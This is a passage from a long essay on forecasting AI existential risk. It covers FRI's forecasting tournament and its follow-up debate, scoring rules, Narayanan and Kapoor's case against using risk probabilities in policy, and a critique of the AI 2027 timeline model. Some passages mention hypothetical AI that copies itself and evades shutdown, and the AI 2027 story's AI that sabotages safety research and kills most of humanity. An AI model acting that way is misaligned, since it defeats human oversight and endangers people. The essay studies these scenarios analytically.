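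In the tournament, the people who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. There is some evidence that skill at reciprocal scoring goes with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over 80 years, so the result doesn't establish that the lower estimates are right.

A more basic problem is that a forecaster's score depends on who else takes part. Suppose a group's median estimate is 1%. One forecaster thinks the risk is 0.5%, another thinks it is 10%, and each assumes that the others' views are somewhat like her own. The first guesses a median of 0.8% and the second guesses 5%, so the first wins easily. If the organisers had recruited more worried people and the median had been 6%, the second would have won, though the risk itself would be the same. Something like this seems to have happened, because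 the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were. That error is a reason to trust their judgement a little less, but it hardly bears on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Percentages or odds

FRI also ran the public survey that titotal cites, in which people gave far lower estimates of the chance of extinction when asked for odds than when asked for percentages. A commenter on FRI's announcement asked whether the experts' high estimates for AI might have the same cause. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

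An FRI employee, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. The commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to 3.8 in a million, and the experts' from 3% to 3 in a million. Both groups would then agree that the risk is negligible.

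These factors are hypothetical, and at the time nobody had run the test on either group. In the public survey, the version with odds also included examples of rare events, so the effect of the format can't be separated from the effect of the examples. Another commenter suspected that the examples mattered more, and suggested repeating the survey with common events, such as a coin landing tails, listed as odds. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the question, using percentages and odds, each with and without examples. Until someone does this with experts, an author who collects estimates should at least publish the exact wording, and could ask half the respondents in each format.

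### Eight weeks with the other side

FRI designed its next project partly to answer the complaint that the tournament's debate had been shallow. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. A version of the results appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

The 11 sceptics had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI expected the 11 members of the concerned group to put existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The main question for both groups was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept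 either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

FRI gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk and arranged three question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the debate took place on an online forum FRI set up for the project, where moderators stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so participants spent roughly 1,200 hours in total.

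| Estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, but little of the change came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had reacted more seriously than they expected to the newly released GPT-4. Only one cited something apparently learned from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

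Misunderstanding does not explain the result well. At the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the arguments they listed for their opponents closely matched those their opponents listed for themselves. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues give the pseudonym "Blake", took on the other side's perspective so fully that he complained of his own team's "smug dismissiveness". But listing an argument is easier than appreciating its strength, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them.

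The two groups' disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, their median estimates were 1% and 32%.

### How far one question can move an estimate

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would be answered by 2030. FRI chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and what their forecast on the main question would be if it were.

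To rank the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty each would remove. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no forecast with probability *p* is

$$H(p) = -p\log_{10}p-(1-p)\log_{10}(1-p)$$

which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.2173 now, and it would be 0.2575 after a yes and 0.1887 after a no. The expected reduction is

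$$0.2173-(0.35\times0.2575+0.65\times0.1887)\approx0.0045$$

Learning the answer to the main question would remove the whole 0.2173, so this crux is worth about 2% as much as that answer. Alice is certain to revise her estimate by between four and eight percentage points, but she will still know very little about whether the catastrophe is coming. By the project's standards, this was a good crux, similar to the best ones for the median concerned participant.

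A second calculation shows how much closer the answer would bring two people. The strongest crux on this measure asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and "Yael", from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake barely moves, so they end up 30.3 points apart. If it is no, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which pool to about 22% using the geometric mean of odds. The expected gap is then

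$$0.222\times30.3+0.778\times19.2\approx21.7$$

The disagreement fell by one point, from 22.7 to 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%.

Probability theory explains part of this poor yield. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Yagudin had used the same reasoning to limit how far a crisis could raise the risk of nuclear war. People whose estimates are consistent but far apart will seldom find a single question likely to bring them together, because if they knew of one, their estimates would already be closer.

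The conditional forecasts were also unreliable. One question asked about two incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several of them changed their estimates because of policy soon afterward.

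### What the cruxes revealed

Some popular topics of debate were irrelevant to the typical member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year up to 2030, whether the US government would require AI testing, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Participants disagreed, though not along group lines, about what much faster growth would mean. If AI or anything else pushed world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070, ten participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried, and four would be unmoved. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of how powerful AI had become.

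For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI would reach 5%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not treat the researchers' change of mind as evidence at all, so the answer to that question would probably leave the two groups further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' opinions more as a sign of new evidence than as something to defer to.

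Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of jobs that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and powerful systems that companies or governments chose not to deploy.

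The concerned group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The groups agreed less than these figures suggest, because the outcomes ranged from extinction to a large fall in human well-being. But the figures show that many sceptics did not dismiss the risk, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

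The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons. The full analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and that both underestimated progress in AI. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

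Because superforecasters and experts tied in accuracy on these questions, neither group can claim a better record, and experts can't argue that knowing the subject made them more accurate.

The mistake about AI progress should raise the low estimates only a little. The sceptics of 2023 already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their median risk estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. An earlier arrival also leaves more years for things to go wrong before 2100, which matters to people who expect AI to take power slowly. The median sceptic put the chance of a very bad outcome at 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the century after. If everything happened ten years sooner, about a tenth of that 12%, or just over one percentage point, would move into this century. That increase would not be enough to move a sceptic into the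 concerned group.

The short-term results also can't show which group is right about extinction. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, and where their predictions matched, the outcomes count equally for or against both groups. They disagree about how a powerful AI would behave and whether people could stop it, which the short-term questions barely address.

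### Why did they not converge?

Lack of time better explains why forecasts moved so little in the tournament than in the 2023 follow-up. In the follow-up, the sceptics had typically spent 80 hours on a single subject, with reading, calls and access to specialists, and their median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points. More time might still help, since the concerned group spent less than half as many hours. FRI also wonders whether smaller groups that met in person would do better.

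Selection probably matters a good deal. FRI chose people for the follow-up because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already gone through the tournament without being persuaded, so they were unlikely to include anyone easily moved by the usual arguments. About the tournament itself, a commenter suggested that the few experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers must be unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for AI risk. The commenter proposed testing participants' personalities and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison.

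Incentives were weak in both projects. The tournament paid people for persuading others and the follow-up paid by the hour, but neither paid anyone for being persuaded. People also run little risk of embarrassment from an estimate for 2100, so they can look for evidence that supports what they already think. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this account. But the sceptics faced the same lack of feedback, so we can't tell from the weak incentives which side was fooling itself.

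Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different long-term expectations, such as how soon AI will far surpass humans and whether it will develop dangerous goals. They also thought that many of the disputes came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent. Sceptics listed the many things that must go wrong before extinction, as Carlsmith had done, and the concerned group listed the many that must go right for survival, as Soares had done. The correlation between people's estimates for AI, disease and nuclear war is consistent with differences in worldview, because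 it suggests that people bring the same habits of mind to every subject. But FRI did not measure worldviews directly, and "worldview" is partly a label for whatever the other explanations don't cover. The effect of worldview is also hard to separate from that of selection, since FRI chose participants for opinions that their worldviews had helped to form.

### Results without agreement

Adversarial collaborators in general seldom end up agreeing. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when each side's intuition holds. These scholars could usually run an experiment to find out, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe in 2100.

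The 2023 project still gave readers more to work with than the two totals, 0.12% and 20%. Readers choosing between them can set aside most arguments about whether powerful AI is coming this century and study how quickly it could take control and why it might try to. Funders can see that a theoretical solution to alignment would cut the median concerned estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. FRI also published the individual forecasts, the reasons for each change, the data behind its rankings, and a calculator that readers can use to look for better cruxes.

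Most of the crux questions resolve by the end of 2030. The participants have already written down how much each answer should change their views, so FRI can later check whether it did.

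## The argument that AI risk probabilities should not guide policy

The people in FRI's two projects disagreed about how likely AI is to destroy humanity, but all of them were willing to put a number on it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on any such number. They did not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results. But they argued that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes them an explanation, and if it relied on a forecast, the forecaster has to provide that explanation.

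### No precedent and no theory

One way to justify a probability estimate to a sceptic is to point to past cases. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

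Estimates of AI risk can depend on which past events AI is compared to, and the historical record doesn't settle which comparison to use. Scott Alexander illustrates this problem well in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, though he rejects the conclusion that risk probabilities should not guide policy. He notes that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one, and by his account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a risk of 100%.

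A forecaster can also derive a probability from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, researchers have tried to work out how much computing power would match a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind this work far shakier than those about asteroids, and knowing when human-level AI will arrive would be of little help in judging whether people could control it.

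That leaves personal judgement, and the estimates from FRI's experts and superforecasters differed by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. They also examined whether a forecaster's good track record is a reason to trust such estimates.

### Scoring a hundredfold exaggeration

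Suppose the true risk of some event is *p* and a forecaster says *q*. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

An honest forecaster who says *p* expects *p*(1 − *p*), and subtracting this leaves a penalty of (*q* − *p*)². If the true risk is 0.01% and the forecaster says 1%, the penalty is

$$(0.01-0.0001)^2\approx0.0001$$

Someone who gives a fair coin a 51% chance of landing heads receives the same penalty, because the Brier score depends on the difference in percentage points between the estimate and the true probability, not on their ratio. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, distinguishes the two errors much better.

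| True risk | Forecast | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

Chance easily hides penalties this small. On a broad mix of questions, it moves a forecaster's score by about 0.3 per question. Over 100 questions, it still moves the average by about 0.03, which is about 300 times the Brier penalty for the exaggeration.

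Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same, except that they answer 1% whenever the true probability is lower. This makes one answer in a hundred wrong and adds an average penalty of less than a millionth per question. Being 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score would require about a trillion questions with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

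This goes too far, because averaging over all questions is a poor way to find errors in the lowest probabilities. Someone who suspects exaggeration can check only the questions on which a forecaster said 1%. If none of 300 unrelated events given that probability happens, that is evidence that the forecasts were too high. The chance of that result is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, if the forecasts are right, and 97% if the true risk is 0.01%. In the thought experiment, the floor exaggerates the risk less, so the same kind of check would need about 3,000 answers at the floor, and therefore about 300,000 questions in all.

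That is still far more than any person answers, and testing a forecast of 0.01% would take a separate set of about 30,000 questions on which the event did not happen. There are also few existing records of forecasts in this range. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the intelligence tournament chose questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They concede that the benefits of superforecasting methods may fall towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested those methods on extreme risks. They suggest logarithmic scoring for such risks.

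Even if forecasters had a perfect record on rare events such as earthquakes and coups, those events might be too different from an AI catastrophe for the record to support their AI risk estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a brilliant election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections would not be a good reason to prepare for the landing.

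### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI existential risk are biased upward. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. In AI safety circles, a high p(doom) can also be a sign of commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism community, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A similar bias among election forecasters would become obvious after a few elections, but extinction forecasts can't be checked against repeated outcomes.

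titotal describes another upward pressure, which he calls humility bias. An imaginary friend, Ed, knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, and Ed's modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700.

Their argument from scoring rules is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of her range. In a footnote, they specify that she should report the mean of her range, even though her "true belief" might be closer to the median. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%, her median is 0.01% and her mean is 0.34%. But 0.34% is her probability of catastrophe, by the same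 addition that Ord and colleagues used for flawed safety arguments, so a scoring rule that leads her to report it has not biased her.

They discuss errors that make estimates too low only in a footnote, where they call these errors less persuasive and beyond the essay's scope, since the people asking for restrictions are the ones relying on high estimates. One such error came in 2015, when the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination after multiplying together the chances of passing a series of stages, each set at 50%. The footnote is a fair way to assign the burden of proof in a debate about laws, but it does not help anyone who wants to know how large the risk is, because listing only upward errors will make any estimate look too high.

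### Refusing to estimate

Alexander wrote his post about inventions and species to rebut the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. In his example, astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, and people would worry even though nobody has a base rate for such an event.

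Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". A reader commented under the essay that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This objection is serious because their test rules out any policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. Although they don't claim that AI will turn out fine, applying their test has much the same effect on policy as believing the risk is tiny.

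A government's choices can also be turned back into a probability. Suppose a policy costs *C* and removes a share *f* of the risk, and the catastrophe would cost *L*. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning the policy is worth adopting if

$$p>\frac{C}{fL}$$

In an invented example, a restriction on AI costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the extinction risk, and eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each. The restriction is then worth its cost only if the risk is above 1 in 8,000. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the restriction as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that. Tetlock and colleagues made the general point in reply to Nassim Taleb, a critic of forecasting tournaments who prefers precaution. They argued that nobody can guard against every threat, so those who choose among threats are already relying on probabilities, and it's better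 to state them and try to improve them.

There are two good answers to this. A government may reject the restriction because it doubts that *f* is positive, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. It may also require a public justification before it coerces anyone. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit, and the acquittal doesn't show that the jurors think he is innocent. The reply from decisions therefore does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy.

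The essay treats unrestricted development as a default that needs no justification. But people who would die in an AI catastrophe could reasonably reject the belief that the technology is safe enough to build. If development and restriction both impose something on people who haven't agreed to it, a government can't stay neutral by ignoring risk estimates.

When the loss is as large as *L*, even a small probability justifies enormous costs, and counting the loss to all future generations pushes the break-even risk towards zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager. This problem is a good reason to distrust the formula at its extremes, but it applies to anyone's probability estimate, however well founded.

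### Words, ranges and ratios

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for events that happen only once. An expert who thinks people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050 might mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency would act differently on each. Alexander also argues that giving a probability doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both get 50%, and anyone can ask how much evidence supports the figure.

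Narayanan and Kapoor cite Alexander's post and largely agree with it. They object to using forecasts about AI in policy because the forecasts are poor. Alexander's best evidence doesn't answer this objection, because it comes from questions whose outcomes become known. He points out that events to which Samotsvety gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, so an oil trader would profit from using its forecasts.

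Alexander argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The hosts of the Increments podcast attack this default in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. The argument is weak because the figure depends on how the outcomes are listed, as Scoblic said of the forecasters' 25%, and Alexander himself criticises people who list a hundred outcomes and give extinction 1%. But he adds that nobody is so ignorant, so the weakness matters little to his wider case.

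The most direct reply came from Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) describes a study in which 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases such as "probably not" very differently. She then asks how much Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would increase the risk, and what range of estimates they mean when they say good policies suit a range. Both questions are fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor make claims about likelihood that nobody can check.

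Her main historical example is Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators were writing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example doesn't rebut the essay, which had already called forecasting track records invaluable in geopolitics.

Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. He sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, which would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. Hickman calls this a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold one. The sceptic's numbers are also inconsistent, since a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times his stated estimate. These errors support her case in a way, because nobody could have caught them if he had said "very unlikely" and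 "somewhat worrying" instead of giving numbers.

Numbers can also be misleading. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousandth as large.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to decide a policy. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* suggests ranges that widen as an event becomes less like anything seen before. If a government can defend only an estimate of between 0.01% and 10%, it can still adopt a measure that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.001% and reject one that is worthwhile only above 20%. But the range doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure that breaks even at 1%, and the expensive proposals may well have break-even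 points within the range.

Decision-makers can sometimes compare actions without estimating the risk. A commenter on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* observes that if an action would halve the odds of a bad outcome, a decision-maker may want to take it whatever the odds were. This helps in choosing between two safety measures that cost the same, but how much to spend on them still depends on the size of the risk.

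### What to ask of a critic who offers no number

Scoblic could answer Samotsvety's 18% with his own 65%, but a critic who thinks estimating these probabilities is unsound has no estimate to offer, and it would be unfair to demand one. Such a critic can still address the best example of the practice. Narayanan and Kapoor chose FRI's 2022 tournament, which they considered the best of its kind, and praised its openness about its methods. They also thanked Ezra Karger, one of its organisers, for feedback on a draft.

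A critic can also propose an alternative to the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, with carefully defined outcomes. For example, they agreed with Metaculus's forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little because the question defined parity only by performance on exams.

They did less well at holding their own claims to the standard they set for others. If no one can justify a figure for the risk from AI, their claim that restrictions would probably increase that risk also needs a justification, which they promised for a later essay. Critics who reject forecasts as unreliable should also say what observation would change their minds. The essay allows that forecasts might one day become reliable enough, but it doesn't describe what that would look like.

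Some replies were careless. The show notes for Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) dismiss the essay as "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", though the essay accepts in principle that unique events can have probabilities. Someone announced the essay on LessWrong as a *New blog post against AI doom*, and a commenter had to explain that it opposed only the use of confident estimates in policy. Hickman disclosed her employer and mostly kept to the argument, but accused the essay of "incongruities and fictions" without identifying the fictions.

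### The joint article in Asterisk

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both reviewed Carlsmith's report and given estimates much higher than his.

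That July, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft from his conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk magazine published the result in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

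Both teams think AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that it will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply. Even Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nothing would be normal about strong AGI arriving within ten years. The teams thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at an errand like booking a flight to Paris in 2029.

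They also agreed on policy. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let current AI control critical systems on its own. Developers should disclose their safety measures and allow independent audits, and governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous, whoever is right about AI's limits.

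The article contains no probability of extinction, which is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can agree on useful policies without one. But most of the agreed measures impose fairly little burden, and the article leaves open whether governments should restrict AI development, the question for which an estimate would matter most.

Some of the agreement also depends on vague wording. Both teams say strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, so for him "probably" means only slightly more than a 50% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI any time soon and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

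They still disagreed about what limits progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought strong AGI would need long experience in the real world, which labs cannot speed up, and they trusted benchmark scores much less as a sign of what AI can do at work. On safety, the *AI 2027* team thought solving alignment was essential because other means of control would fail against superhuman systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on controls outside the model.

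### Both positions in 2026

By the time of the joint article, the *AI 2027* team had moved their median dates back because of events since April and improvements to their model. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. The team still thought strong AGI was more likely than not within a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor were turning their essay into a book. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. According to a critical summary, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they now favour policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage from many kinds of failure. The dispute remained open in May 2026, when Thompson (2026) made whether AI is normal the central question of *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

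Both teams said in the joint article that they were working on measures that could tell the two futures apart early. Narayanan and Kapoor have also partly specified what would change their minds. They acknowledge, in a passage quoted in a footnote to the article, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI to build better AI. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. However, "fairly general-purpose" is vague enough that people could easily disagree about whether a product has passed this test.

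## The AI 2027 timeline model: an outside audit and the authors' response

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to a whole class of AI forecasts, while the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, read the code of a single forecast. In June 2025 he published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and others had released that April.

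### The story and its date

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain uses it for AI research, and each generation helps build a better one. By December the company has an AI far better than the best humans at all mental work. China has stolen an earlier version and is a few months behind. When OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

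The story has two endings. If the committee votes to race on, the AI spreads through government and industry, directs the building of robot factories, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer design, and by luck this works. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland gave a less than 50% chance that an AI in control with its own goals would kill all humans. He recalled that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story.

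The timeline model covers only the arrival date of the superhuman coder. An estimate of extinction risk by 2030 depends heavily on that date, because everything else in the scenario takes time, but an estimate for the whole century depends on it much less.

The authors chose 2027 because it was roughly their mode, the single year they considered most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. For example, a forecaster might give superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 50% after that. The mode is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 23%, and the median is the end of 2029.

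According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI (AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work) was 2027 when the group began writing and 2028 when it published. Lifland's was 2031. Setting the story a year later would have taken a lot of work, so the authors kept the date and wrote in the first footnote that their medians were somewhat longer.

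The authors worked on the scenario and the model at the same time, although many readers assumed that the model had produced the scenario. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the scenario if the model had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible, but otherwise they used the model mostly as a check. A flaw in the model therefore does not refute the scenario, but the model also gave the scenario less support than its graphs suggested.

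### How the model works

The model starts from measurements by METR, which times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes with an 80% success rate. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. The simpler of the model's two methods extends that trend.

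1. Start at 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading system in early 2025.
2. Assume that the next doubling takes about 4.5 months.
3. Continue until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set this at ten years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks.
4. Add a few months for making the system fast and cheap.
5. Shorten the total, because AI will increasingly speed up AI research.

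The program repeats this many times with values drawn at random from each forecaster's ranges, which gives a spread of arrival dates. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. He gave another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down.

### A curve that reaches infinity

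titotal's central finding concerns the superexponential runs. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ months, the second takes 0.9*T*₀, the third 0.81*T*₀, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

$$T_0\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1})=T_0\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds *T*₀/0.1. With *T*₀ at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, and the formula gives meaningless complex numbers after that.

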